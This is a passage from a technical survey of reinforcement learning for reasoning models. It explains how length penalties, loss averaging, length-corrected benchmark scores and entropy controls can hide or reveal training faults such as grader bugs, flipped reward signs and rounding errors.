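They divide by the mean because they found that dividing by the standard deviation penalizes extra tokens most heavily on easy prompts. A model's answers to an easy prompt tend to be similar in length, so the standard deviation is small and a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. In Arora and Zanette's formula with α = 0.4, adding 100 tokens to an answer of average length lowers the reward by about 0.15 if the standard deviation is 50 tokens, but by only 0.005 if it is 2,000.

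After 800 steps with this type of penalty at a weight of 0.2, Li and colleagues' model used 1,265 tokens on MATH-500 and had an accuracy of 60.5%. With ordinary GRPO, it used 5,788 tokens and had an accuracy of 87.2%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the penalty reduced length by only 19%, and accuracy was about the same. In one compressed answer they show, the model was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote a single garbled line of trigonometry and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. An average over easy and hard prompts would have understated this damage, which is one reason to split length by group.

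### Token budgets in the prompt

L1, a method that Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck published in 2025, puts a token budget N into the prompt and penalises the distance from it. In the exact version, the reward is

$$R=\mathbf 1\{\text{correct}\}-\lambda\,|\ell-N|$$

This is a fixed target, but it doesn't behave like the proportional control in the feedback model, because the penalty for each extra token is the same however far the response is from the budget. Suppose λ is 0.0002 and a grading bug adds 0.0001 to the reward for each extra token. Each token over budget still lowers the reward by a net 0.0001, so the best length remains exactly N. If the bug adds 0.0003 per token instead, the reward keeps rising with length and responses grow to the cap. An exact budget can therefore hide this kind of bug completely while the bug's reward per token is below λ, then stop controlling length altogether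 once it exceeds λ.

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* used L1 after its main RLVR stage. Each prompt ended with an instruction to think for a maximum of N tokens, with N chosen from 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The team trained for about 300 steps with L1's exact penalty to teach the model to follow budgets, then for about 100 steps with L1's maximum version to shorten reasoning where possible. The maximum version is closer to a one-sided limit, but it still puts some downward pressure on responses below the ceiling. The team kept its earlier training settings, so several controls acted on length at the same time.

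Average length is of little use for monitoring such a run. If the five budgets come up equally often, a model that follows them exactly averages 6,349 tokens in every condition. The average is also noisy: with 512 prompts, the random choice of N alone gives it a standard deviation of about 250 tokens. Dividing each response's length by its budget removes this noise and shows how closely the model follows the budgets, although a weak fault could still go undetected.

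To check how a general drift in length affects a formula's scores, a reviewer can double every length and recompute the scores. The table shows this check for four correct answers to one prompt, with lengths of 6,000, 8,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens.

| Control | Mean score | Mean score after doubling | Class for average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* soft punishment | 1.00 | 0.78 | One-sided limit |
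| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Constant pressure |
| Kimi k1.5, weight 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Constant pressure |
| GR³, α = 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Constant pressure |
| L1-Exact, N = 8,000, λ = 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Fixed target |

For L1 and *DAPO*, the average length term is useful to log because it changes when response length drifts, though in *DAPO* only once responses enter the penalised interval. For the relative penalties, the average is uninformative, so drift has to be tracked with the raw token count.

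### Adding the penalty or multiplying by it

Li and colleagues argue that adding a length term to the reward lets the model gain reward by changing the length of its answers without improving them. In their experiments, every coefficient they tried for an added penalty caused length to fall rapidly and performance to drop severely. With their own method, GR³, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.1% on AIME 2024 using 7,923 tokens per answer, while ordinary GRPO reached 57.1% using 11,079. Training collapsed when they used the Kimi k1.5 formula, but they were testing it as a rival to their method, so that result alone doesn't show that the formula fails when its designers tune it.

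With rewards of 0 and 1, multiplying the reward by a length factor is equivalent to adding a length penalty to right answers only, as their appendix shows. In RLVR, the choice between adding and multiplying therefore matters less than whether wrong answers are exempt from the penalty.

Even with that exemption, a penalty can press harder than its coefficient suggests. If every answer in a group is right, only the length term λS varies. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and the coefficient cancels:

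$$A=\frac{\lambda S-\lambda\bar S}{\lambda\,\sigma_S}=\frac{S-\bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

A coefficient of 0.01 then penalizes length as strongly as one of 0.2. This may explain why, in Li and colleagues' test of the Arora and Zanette penalty, cutting the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.01 only increased response length on MATH-500 from 1,265 to 1,349 tokens. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 76.0% but remained well below GRPO's. *DAPO* avoids the problem by discarding groups in which every answer is right. A team that keeps those groups can't judge the strength of its length penalty from the configuration file.

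Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, measured similar damage from a linear penalty on right answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it cut the average from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. They blame the group mean. With n right answers out of G and a reward of 1 − γℓ for each right answer, the advantage of a right answer before any division by the standard deviation is

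$$\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)-\gamma\left(\ell-\frac{n}{G}\,\bar\ell_{\text{right}}\right)$$

If two of eight answers are right and those two average 8,000 tokens, the formula compares each with 2,000 tokens instead of 8,000. A right answer of average length therefore looks 6,000 tokens too long.

The algebra is correct, but it may not explain the experiment, because the linear-penalty run used GRPO. If the right answers have similar lengths, the penalty scales all their rewards by the same factor, and GRPO removes that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The explanation fits better when the trainer skips this division. The penalty coefficient also cancels in groups where every answer is right, which could account for much of the damage, particularly on easy problems.

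### When the grader affects length

One reason for watching length was that it doesn't come from the grader. Penalties that depend on correctness weaken that reason. Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues tested, makes the link explicit:

$$R=\mathbf 1\{\text{correct}\}-\beta\,\ell\,\max\!\left(\text{acc},\,\tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

Here acc is the measured accuracy on the prompt. If a parser starts to reject correct answers, acc falls, the penalty weakens and responses can grow longer. If the grader starts to accept wrong answers, the penalty strengthens and responses get shorter. A grading fault can therefore cause a change in length that someone looking only at the length curve might attribute to a change in problem difficulty.

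The effect of a flipped reward sign on length also depends on the form of the penalty. If the trainer flips the task reward and then adds a separate length penalty, as in *DAPO*'s formula, long responses stay rare while training favours wrong answers. The penalty keeps length looking normal, much as the KL penalty kept the text fluent in Ziegler and colleagues' run. If the penalty multiplies the task reward, the flip reverses the length preference as well. Under Arora and Zanette's formula, a short right answer then gets −0.89, a long right answer −0.71 and a wrong answer 0. Training suppresses short right answers most, and the length pressure disappears as right answers do. Length can then drift more freely, which gives a monitor a better chance of catching the fault.

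If the parser instead rejects every answer, a penalty that exempts wrong answers gives every rollout the same score, so the model stops learning and length stays flat. An added penalty on all responses becomes the only source of learning, and length falls quickly. With L1-Exact, the model keeps learning to hit its length budgets, so the length metrics look excellent even though the task reward provides no training signal. These predictions assume that the trainer keeps groups in which every answer fails. If it drops them, the number of discarded groups jumps instead.

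Length penalties can also change the sign of a response's advantage when rewards are graded, meaning they have many possible values. Take two responses with quality scores of 0.80 and 0.78 and lengths of 1,500 and 500 tokens. GR³ with α = 0.33 changes these scores to 0.54 and 0.67, so the slightly better response gets the negative advantage. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied GR³ to stored groups of responses and counted how often an advantage changed sign. The average was 11.73% of cases with graded rewards and 0.30% when they converted the same rewards to two values.

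Ordinary RLVR is closer to the second case, but its rewards aren't always binary. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* adds partial credit for following format rules and for reasoning in the language of the prompt. A team that mixes rewards this way can compute advantages with and without the length term and log how often the sign changes. This directly measures control effort.

Weng and colleagues prevent reversals by computing advantages from quality alone, then adding a bonus only to shorter responses that already have a positive advantage. Two models trained this way gave responses about 32% shorter than under quality-only training and kept 102.0% and 98.4% of its gain in average quality. Two earlier methods kept 68.3% to 75.5% of the gain at similar compression. The experiments covered open-ended tasks rather than verifiable ones.

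### Loss averaging as an unintended length control

A trainer can influence length even when the reward has no length term. The original GRPO objective averages the loss within each rollout and then across the G rollouts in a group, so each token in a rollout of ℓ tokens has weight 1/(Gℓ). If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000, each token in the longer answer is discouraged a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers only weakly. Among right answers, it reinforces each token more strongly in the short ones.

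The *DAPO* team found that this sample-level averaging led to an unhealthy rise in both length and entropy, because it did too little to suppress gibberish and repetition in very long responses. They switched to token-level averaging, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group and gives every token equal weight. Accuracy rose only from 41% to 42%, but they reported more stable training and healthier growth in length. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* divides by a constant instead, to avoid a bias that arises because harder prompts tend to produce longer responses.

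Averaging influences length indirectly, by an amount that depends on the model. Nohara and colleagues measured the standard deviation of response lengths for the same prompt as a fraction of the mean. In the first ten steps, it was 1.10 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no reasoning training of this kind, and 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a reasoning model's outputs. A wider spread makes the per-token weights more unequal. With sample-level averaging, training was stable on the DeepSeek model but unstable on the Qwen model, where wrong answers were much longer than right ones.

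A rise in length can therefore come entirely from wrong answers. If half of the answers are right and stay at 3,000 tokens while the wrong ones grow from 3,000 to 6,000, the mean rises to 4,500. On a chart, this could look like a model learning to reason at greater length. Two runs with different averaging also need separate baselines, even if their reward settings are the same.

### Which lengths worked best on two small models

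The same paper compares several controls on these two models under otherwise similar conditions. Nohara and colleagues had a budget of 576 GPU-hours and used 16 rollouts per prompt, with caps of about 8,000 tokens for the Qwen model and 16,000 for the DeepSeek model. They ran sample-level and token-level averaging without a length penalty, and three explicit controls: the Arora and Zanette penalty, ALP, and DRPO, which uses a different training objective that gives more weight to shorter correct answers. They reported results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500 after 640 steps for Qwen and 480 for DeepSeek.

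For Qwen, longer responses generally meant higher accuracy, and stronger length penalties consistently lowered it. DeepSeek's accuracy was highest at an intermediate length, with moderate penalties. The authors suggest that the Qwen model still had to acquire reasoning patterns through long exploratory responses, while the DeepSeek model already had them. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways.

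To explain the DeepSeek result, they sampled each AIME and AMC problem 64 times and each MATH-500 problem 16 times, and checked whether the most common answer was right and what share of the samples agreed with it. In the long-output failure, the most common answer was right about as often as before, or more often, but fewer samples agreed with it. For example, if the right answer appears in 40 of 64 samples and later in only 28, it may still be the most common answer, but accuracy has fallen from 63% to 44%. In the short-output failure, the most common answer was wrong more often and the answers were also scattered. They attribute this to too little reasoning.

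They checked two simpler explanations for the DeepSeek pattern. It persisted when they compared models after equal training time instead of equal steps, so the runs with short responses had not just trained on too few tokens. It also persisted with the 64,000-token evaluation cap. Still, the study covers two small models on mathematics, and one ALP run failed and needed a restart. The results support the claim that the best length depends on the model more strongly than they support any particular target length.

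A reviewer can't tell from the direction of a length change alone whether it is good or bad, because the same reduction can help one model and hurt another. A run with no length penalty isn't a neutral reference either, since the unpenalised DeepSeek runs ended up with responses longer than was best.

The paper also reports a case where filtering hid a length change. The authors tried GFPO, which samples a group of answers and trains only on the shortest, in this case 8 of 16. Early in training, the logged responses were shorter than in the uncontrolled baseline, but only because the code computed average length after discarding the eight longest. Length rose on the training data, especially later on, and rose more on the validation data. The authors could not reproduce the length reduction reported for GFPO and left GFPO out of the main comparison.

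### Scores that correct for length

Length corrections also appear in evaluation. Their best-known form comes from chat benchmarks, where a language model acts as judge and tends to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval reports how often the judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline model's answer. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version that fits a logistic regression to these judgments. In simplified notation, the probability of a win on instruction x is

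$$\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\theta+\varphi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{\sigma_{\Delta\ell}}+\psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term, θ, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The second is the effect of the difference in length between the two answers, Δℓ, scaled by the standard deviation of those differences. The third accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The corrected score is the average predicted win probability with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

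Length correction is useful for ranking models, but it removes the information needed to check for length drift. Suppose θ = 0.2, φ = 1 and the difficulty term is zero. A checkpoint whose answers match the baseline's length wins 55% of comparisons. A later checkpoint with the same θ, whose answers are one standard deviation longer, wins about 72%, but its corrected score is still 55%.

The correction can also remove too little of the length effect. If a checkpoint lengthens every answer by about the same amount, the length term is nearly constant across instructions, and the regression can hardly distinguish it from θ. Some of the length increase may then appear in the corrected score as better quality.

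*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists many other scores that combine accuracy and length. One divides the square of accuracy by average length. A checkpoint with 60% accuracy and an average of 9,000 tokens gets the same score as one with 40% accuracy and 4,000 tokens, so shorter responses can fully offset a loss of 20 percentage points in accuracy.

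Peng and colleagues use a score that compares accuracy p and length L with a base model:

$$\text{AES}=\frac{L_b-L}{L_b}+\begin{cases}3\,(p-p_b)/p_b & p\ge p_b\\ -5\,(p_b-p)/p_b & p<p_b\end{cases}$$

The formula penalises lost accuracy heavily, but in the paper's own results it still ranked a less accurate model higher because that model's answers were shorter. Across four benchmarks, the model trained with a linear length penalty scored 0.25 and the model trained without a penalty scored 0.23. Compared with the base model, the first was slightly less accurate on average and lost five points on GSM8K, while the second gained about three points on average and almost four on GSM8K.

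Some 2026 papers report quality and length separately. Weng and colleagues report the share of the quality gain retained and the reduction in length, along with benchmark scores and token counts. The individual scores are needed because an average can hide a fall on one benchmark. GLM-4.7-Flash retained 98.4% of the quality gain, but its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 53.0 before training to 39.0 after. Training without length control caused most of that fall, and large gains on other benchmarks outweighed it in the average.

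Li and colleagues also report token counts alongside their chat scores. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO scored 53.5 and averaged 1,670 tokens. The GR³ version scored slightly higher, at 55.8, and averaged 765 tokens, less than half as many.

Anyone who publishes a corrected or combined score for a series of checkpoints should give these raw numbers for each benchmark:

- accuracy or win rate before any correction;
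- mean tokens per answer over all responses, including the reasoning, with the median and 95th percentile to show whether the whole distribution or only the tail moved;
- the share of responses cut off, and the token cap;
- for a regression-based score, the fitted length coefficient φ and the average length difference from a fixed baseline.

Zhu and Li also describe measuring the share of questions answered correctly within k tokens, which works well over a series of checkpoints. Computing this share at 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens shows whether the model is using fewer or more tokens to reach correct answers, a drift that a single value of k can miss.

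A token cap can equalise response lengths in an evaluation without a regression on length. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* limits reasoning to 4,096 tokens in its own evaluations, then adds an answer prefix so that the model gives a final answer. This is a reasonable way to compare models under the same token limit, but it can hide growth in length. If a checkpoint's natural reasoning length grew from 5,000 tokens to 15,000, the measured length would be 4,096 both times.

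## Checking entropy: bonuses, target values and clip-higher

Unlike length controls, which mostly push length down, entropy controls mostly push entropy up, because RLVR tends to lower it. They are therefore more likely to hide a fall in entropy than a rise, but how much they hide depends on the update rule.

### A fixed entropy bonus

The simplest control adds a multiple of token entropy to the training objective:

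$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)+\alpha\,H(\pi_\theta)$$

With an entropy bonus of α = 0.002, raising average entropy by 0.1 adds 0.0002 to the reward. The bonus per unit of entropy is the same at an entropy of 0.05 as at 0.5, so it doesn't get stronger as entropy falls, and a fault that lowers entropy stays mostly visible.

A constant entropy-bonus coefficient can stop working partway through a run. In one run in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025), entropy was stable early on but fluctuated sharply after step 200, while performance stopped improving. In another experiment, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the run with a bonus (α = 0.002) began to swing around step 175, by which time the run without one had lost most of its entropy. Test scores levelled off in both runs at about that point. An alarm that requires 25 consecutive low readings could miss these swings,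 because every upward swing resets the count.

The coefficient is also hard to choose in advance. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the bonus is highly sensitive to both the coefficient and the training data. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on easy and hard mathematics with several coefficients. A stronger bonus raised accuracy on the hard set, lowered it on the easy set and made responses longer. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both sets and length rose sharply. Because the bonus also affects response length, a team that changes the bonus needs a new baseline for length.

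### A floor under entropy

Skywork-OR1's developers made the coefficient adjust itself around a target entropy δ. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* gives the rule, which in slightly different notation is

$$\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k & H_k<\delta\\ 0 & H_k\ge\delta\end{cases}\qquad c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+\beta & H_k<\delta\\ c_k-\beta & H_k\ge\delta\end{cases}$$

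The trainer applies the bonus only while entropy is below δ. It raises the stored coefficient c by a fixed amount β after each step with the bonus and lowers c by β after each step without it.

In an invented example, δ is 0.200, β is 0.001 and c starts at 0.002. A fault lowers entropy by 0.010 per step, and each 0.001 of applied coefficient raises entropy by 0.005 per step.

| Step | Entropy | Stored c | Applied α | Entropy without the control |
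|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.190 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.195 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The next reading is 0.205, against 0.145 without the control. On a chart, this looks like ordinary noise around 0.200.

If the fault instead raises entropy by 0.010 per step, starting from 0.205, α stays at zero. The readings are then 0.205, 0.215, 0.225, 0.235 and 0.245, the same as they would be without the control, so the whole rise is visible.

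During those five steps, c falls from 0.002 to −0.002. The rule as written sets no lower limit on c, so if entropy then dropped below δ, the trainer would at first apply a negative bonus and push entropy down further. An implementation needs a floor at zero, and a reviewer should check for it.

The rule limits entropy on only one side, but RLVR keeps pushing entropy down, so a run can spend most of its time at that limit. There the rule behaves like a fixed target with integral control. The results table in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* lists an entropy of 0.197 for a run with δ = 0.2. With δ set to the model's entropy before training, 0.366, entropy fell sharply before recovering, and the table lists 0.309. A fast fall in entropy can therefore still be visible for a while under this rule.

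An entropy floor could hide a data loader that keeps serving the same few problems. In the same paper, smaller and less diverse training sets led to lower entropy, but a model trained on 616 problems scored about as well as one trained on 17,000. Test scores might therefore not reveal the fault, and entropy might not either if the floor keeps it from dropping.

### Bands and anchored targets

Shen's own method, AEnt, sets an upper limit on entropy as well as a lower one. It updates the coefficient λ as follows, and then clips λ to a permitted range:

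$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\beta\max(H_{\text{low}}-H,\,0)-\beta\max(H-H_{\text{high}},\,0)$$

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the entropy limits were 0.15 and 0.24, and β was 0.002. The coefficient λ started at 0.002 and could move between 0.0006 and 0.009. From that starting value, if entropy drops to 0.10 and stays there, λ rises by 0.0001 per step and reaches its maximum after 70 steps. If entropy instead rises to 0.34 and stays there, λ falls by 0.0002 per step and reaches its minimum after seven.

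The minimum value of λ is positive, so even there the bonus pushes entropy up, though less strongly. So although the rule has two limits, it can cancel a rise in entropy only to the extent that the bonus was keeping entropy up.

A target such as 0.2 doesn't suit every run, because initial entropy depends on the base model, the data and the sampling temperature. Zhang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), sets the target as a fraction τ of the entropy at the first training step:

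$$H^{*}=\tau H_0,\qquad \alpha_{t+1}=\max\!\big(0,\ \alpha_t+\eta\,\operatorname{sgn}(H^{*}-H_t)\big)$$

They recommend a τ of 0.4 to 0.6. At each step, the coefficient rises by η if entropy is below the target and falls by η if it is above, but it never goes below zero.

Because the target is a fraction τ of the initial entropy, a fault that changes the initial entropy also changes the target. Suppose a healthy run starts at 0.50, so with τ = 0.4 its target is 0.20. If a wrong temperature setting doubles the initial entropy to 1.00, the target becomes 0.40, and entropy can settle there and look normal on a chart that plots it against the target. Comparing the initial entropy with that of earlier runs would catch this.

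AER also gives harder prompts a larger share of the bonus. If a fraction g of the rollouts for a prompt is right, the coefficient for that prompt is

$$\lambda(q)=\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ \rho-g)}{\rho}$$

with ρ = 0.2 as the default. A prompt with 4 right answers out of 16 gets no bonus, one with 2 gets 0.375α, and one with none gets the full α. This makes the control depend on the grader. If a parser rejects every answer on some topic, all the advantages there are zero, and apart from any KL penalty, the entropy bonus is the only thing training the model on those prompts. The model becomes less certain on that topic, and the controller lowers α for all prompts to keep the average on target. A trainer that discards groups with identical scores, as *DAPO* does, avoids this.

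*Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* describes a coefficient that switches between raising and lowering entropy during a run. The coefficient depends on how much the distributions of positive and negative samples differ, so a grading fault could affect it too.

### How clip-higher changes entropy

Clip-higher contains no entropy term. *DAPO* explains its effect on entropy with two example tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage. With an upper bound of 0.2, a token at probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. A token at 0.01 has a limit of 0.012. Raising the bound to 0.28 raises the second token's limit to 0.0128 and doesn't affect the first. In *DAPO*'s measurements, the tokens that hit the upper bound had a mean probability below 0.2.

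The gain is small for one batch but compounds. If training raises the unlikely token's probability as far as the bound allows in each of ten successive batches, the probability ends at 0.062 with the lower bound and 0.118 with the higher one.

In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) work out which updates raise entropy. With a positive advantage, reinforcing a token that is already likely concentrates the distribution, and reinforcing an unlikely one spreads it out. With a negative advantage, these effects reverse. They tested all four cases by changing the clipping only for tokens with probabilities above 0.7 or below 0.3, and entropy moved in the predicted directions.

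The configuration doesn't specify how much entropy clip-higher will add. That depends on how often unlikely tokens appear in successful rollouts and on how many updates the trainer makes per batch, because at the first update every ratio is 1 and neither bound is active. Because clip-higher influences entropy indirectly, it doesn't restore entropy after a fault, but it makes the normal level hard to predict. Entropy stayed roughly flat under clip-higher in the *JustRL* run and rose in the experiments below.

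*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compared clip-higher with three other changes to the clipping bounds, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Clip-Lower lets tokens with negative advantages lose more probability, Clip-Tighter lets them lose less, and Clip-Free removes both bounds. The first row is ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks.

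| Setting | Permitted ratio | Range for a token at 0.01 | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.80–1.20 | 0.0080–0.0120 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.80–1.28 | 0.0080–0.0128 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Clip-Lower | 0.72–1.20 | 0.0072–0.0120 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88–1.20 | 0.0088–0.0120 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| Clip-Free | No limit | No limit | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Raising the upper bound by 0.08 multiplied entropy by about 30 and changed accuracy by one point. Clip-Free removes the upper bound but raised entropy much less, probably because it also removes the lower bound, which protects unlikely tokens in failed rollouts.

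Entropy also depends on the number of updates per batch. With the default clipping bounds, it was 0.118 at one update, 0.023 at two and 0.018 at four. Under clip-higher, extra updates instead made entropy rise faster. An alarm threshold from a run with different clipping or update settings is therefore nearly useless.

### Controls that push in both directions

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes two controllers that use the entropy of the first iteration as their target. One of them, ADAPO, adjusts clip-higher. It multiplies the upper bound by 1.05 when entropy is too low and by 0.95 when entropy is too high, keeping the bound between 0.20 and 0.32. Starting from 0.28, the bound can reach the top of that range in three updates or the bottom in seven, after which ADAPO cannot move it further in that direction.

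The other, REPO, adjusts each token's advantage so that training reinforces unlikely tokens more and likely ones less. Its controller doubles the strength of this adjustment when entropy is too low and halves it when entropy is too high. Once the strength gets very small, the controller can make it negative, which pushes entropy down. REPO therefore reacts far faster than Ziegler and colleagues' KL controller, so an alarm has much less time to detect the transient.

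*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse, and controls entropy by adjusting their weight. Training only on those tokens gave an entropy of 0.015, while training only on tokens with negative advantages gave 0.884. The controller keeps the weight between 0 and 1, lowering it by 0.05 per step while entropy is below 0.2 and raising it otherwise. This gave an entropy of 0.187. If a strong downward push kept entropy below 0.2, the weight could fall from 1 to 0 in 20 steps, and the model would then train only on tokens with negative advantages.

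| Control | Class for entropy | A fault that lowers entropy | A fault that raises entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | Constant pressure | Mostly visible | Mostly visible |
| Skywork-OR1 rule | One-sided limit | Hidden at the floor | Visible |
| AEnt | One-sided limit in effect | Hidden below the band, until λ reaches its maximum | Mostly visible |
| AER | One-sided limit in effect | Hidden at the target | Mostly visible |
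| Clip-higher | Indirect influence | Visible, but the baseline is uncertain | Visible, but the baseline is uncertain |
| ADAPO | Fixed target with a limited range | Hidden until the bound reaches 0.32 | Hidden until the bound reaches 0.20 |
| Weight on positive advantages | Fixed target with a limited range | Hidden until the weight reaches 0 | Hidden until the weight reaches 1 |
| REPO | Fixed target | Hidden | Hidden |

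The last column matters when checking for a flipped reward sign. According to Petrenko and colleagues' analysis, entropy falls when high advantages tend to go to tokens the model already considers likely. If that holds in a healthy run, flipping the sign reverses the relationship, so entropy should rise at first. An entropy floor would leave that rise visible, but REPO would counteract it.

Chen and colleagues also tried a control that makes entropy oscillate. Entropy falls to a lower limit, a fifth of its initial value, then different clipping bounds raise it until it passes an upper limit, and the cycle repeats. The upper limit declines over the run until it meets the lower one. If entropy starts at 0.50, the limits halfway through are 0.10 and 0.30. Swings between them are normal, so an alarm for such a run has to use the same moving limits.

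### How rounding changed an entropy curve

Petrenko and colleagues traced a large change in entropy to number formats. Common training software rounds model outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits, and computes the probability ratio from two rounded log-probabilities. For tokens with probabilities between about 0.0003 and 0.018, neighbouring log-probabilities in bfloat16 are 1/32 apart, so the computed ratio moves in steps of about 3%. If a token's probability rises from 0.0102 to 0.01204, the true ratio is 1.18 but the computed ratio is 1.21, so a trainer with an upper bound of 1.2 clips the token's update too early.

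The team found that with rounding, tokens reached the upper bound more often and the lower bound less often than with full precision. This is the reverse of clip-higher, and it favours a fall in entropy. They attribute the change in clipping to an upward bias in the ratio, which they prove exists. But for a token with probability 0.01, the average bias is below 0.01% if the rounding errors are independent, so this explanation is probably incomplete, though the measured change in clipping doesn't depend on it.

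They then kept the outputs in full precision and trained in FP16, a 16-bit format with more significant digits, which also brought the probabilities from the sampling engine and the training code closer together. They tested this with *DAPO*'s clipping settings on an 8-billion-parameter model learning to use software tools. Entropy had collapsed before the two changes and rose rapidly after them. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

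The unwanted rounding counts as objective corruption because the trainer was in effect applying different clipping bounds from those in its configuration. Entropy had no target in these runs, and it fell substantially. This is good evidence that uncontrolled entropy can reveal a fault in the update itself, though we can infer little from it about corrupted rewards. If ADAPO had been active, it would have countered the fall by raising the upper bound, probably to its maximum of 0.32. The result also means an upgrade to the training software can change the normal entropy level, so a team should rerun its baseline after upgrading.

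### Entropy from tokens that don't matter

Uncertainty about which method to use adds very little to the average entropy of a long response, so uncertainty about filler words can easily make up for its loss. Suppose a response of 8,000 tokens contains 20 points at which the model is evenly split between two methods. Each point has an entropy of 0.69, and together they add 0.0017 to the average. If the average starts at 0.2000 and the model comes to settle on one method every time, the average falls to 0.1983, a change no one would notice.

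Very little noise is also enough to make up the difference. If the model spreads a total probability of about 0.00008 evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens at each position, average entropy returns to 0.2000. This adds less than one random token per response on average.

An entropy bonus rewards such noise directly, because it pushes the model towards a flat distribution over the whole vocabulary, including nonsense tokens. Shen argues that this is why entropy bonuses help in robotics and games, where there are few possible actions, but do little for language models. In a synthetic test with 100,000 actions, a bonus improved results when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were.

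AEnt therefore uses a "clamped" entropy, which drops the least likely tokens at each position and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If Shen's setting of 0.33 refers to a share of the vocabulary, as the definition suggests, about 100,000 of 150,000 tokens would remain, and the clamped entropy would still include most of the nonsense tokens.

Evidence from real training is indirect. In one of Shen's comparisons, entropy grew out of control with a constant coefficient. Responses got longer and filled with repeated reasoning patterns, while test scores were similar to those with the adaptive coefficient. Similarly, in the clipping comparison, Clip-Higher had 30 times the entropy of the default setting, but the share of mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 71.3% to 73.8%. On coding and instruction-following tasks, that share fell from 52.5%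 to 49.3%. Mathematics results would probably have improved more if most of the added entropy had gone into trying different methods, although some of these benchmarks left little room for improvement.

Neither study measured which tokens accounted for the extra uncertainty. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also found that the diversity of responses rose and fell with entropy, so average entropy does provide some information about exploration. The relationship between entropy and accuracy was much less consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on a coding benchmark.

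## Whether entropy reveals a corrupted reward: the random-reward experiments

Uncontrolled entropy exposed the rounding fault in the update in Petrenko and colleagues' runs. The easiest way to study whether entropy also exposes a fault in the reward is to train on a random reward, which carries no information about the response. A real bug can produce such a reward by attaching scores to the wrong rollouts within each group, so that the advantages no longer depend on which answers are right. Shuffling the scores doesn't change their average, so the mean-reward curve looks normal at first.

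### What the covariance estimate predicts

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived an estimate of how one update changes entropy. For a single position in a response, it is

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

where π(a) is the probability of token a, A(a) is its advantage and η is the learning rate.

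Suppose the model chooses between a right token with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.1, with rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.9 gives advantages of 0.1 and −0.9. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.198, so with a step size of η = 0.1, the entropy of 0.325 should fall by about 0.020. After the update, the actual fall is 0.019. If the unlikely token is rewarded instead, the covariance changes sign and entropy rises by 0.020.

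Under a random reward, the advantage is independent of the token and averages zero, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ln\pi, A)=\mathbb E[\ln\pi]\,\mathbb E[A]-\mathbb E[\ln\pi]\,\mathbb E[A]=0$$

The estimate therefore predicts flat entropy, apart from noise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this prediction fails in their random-reward runs, mainly because the estimate ignores clipping. If the prediction had held, a flat curve would have been a useful warning sign.

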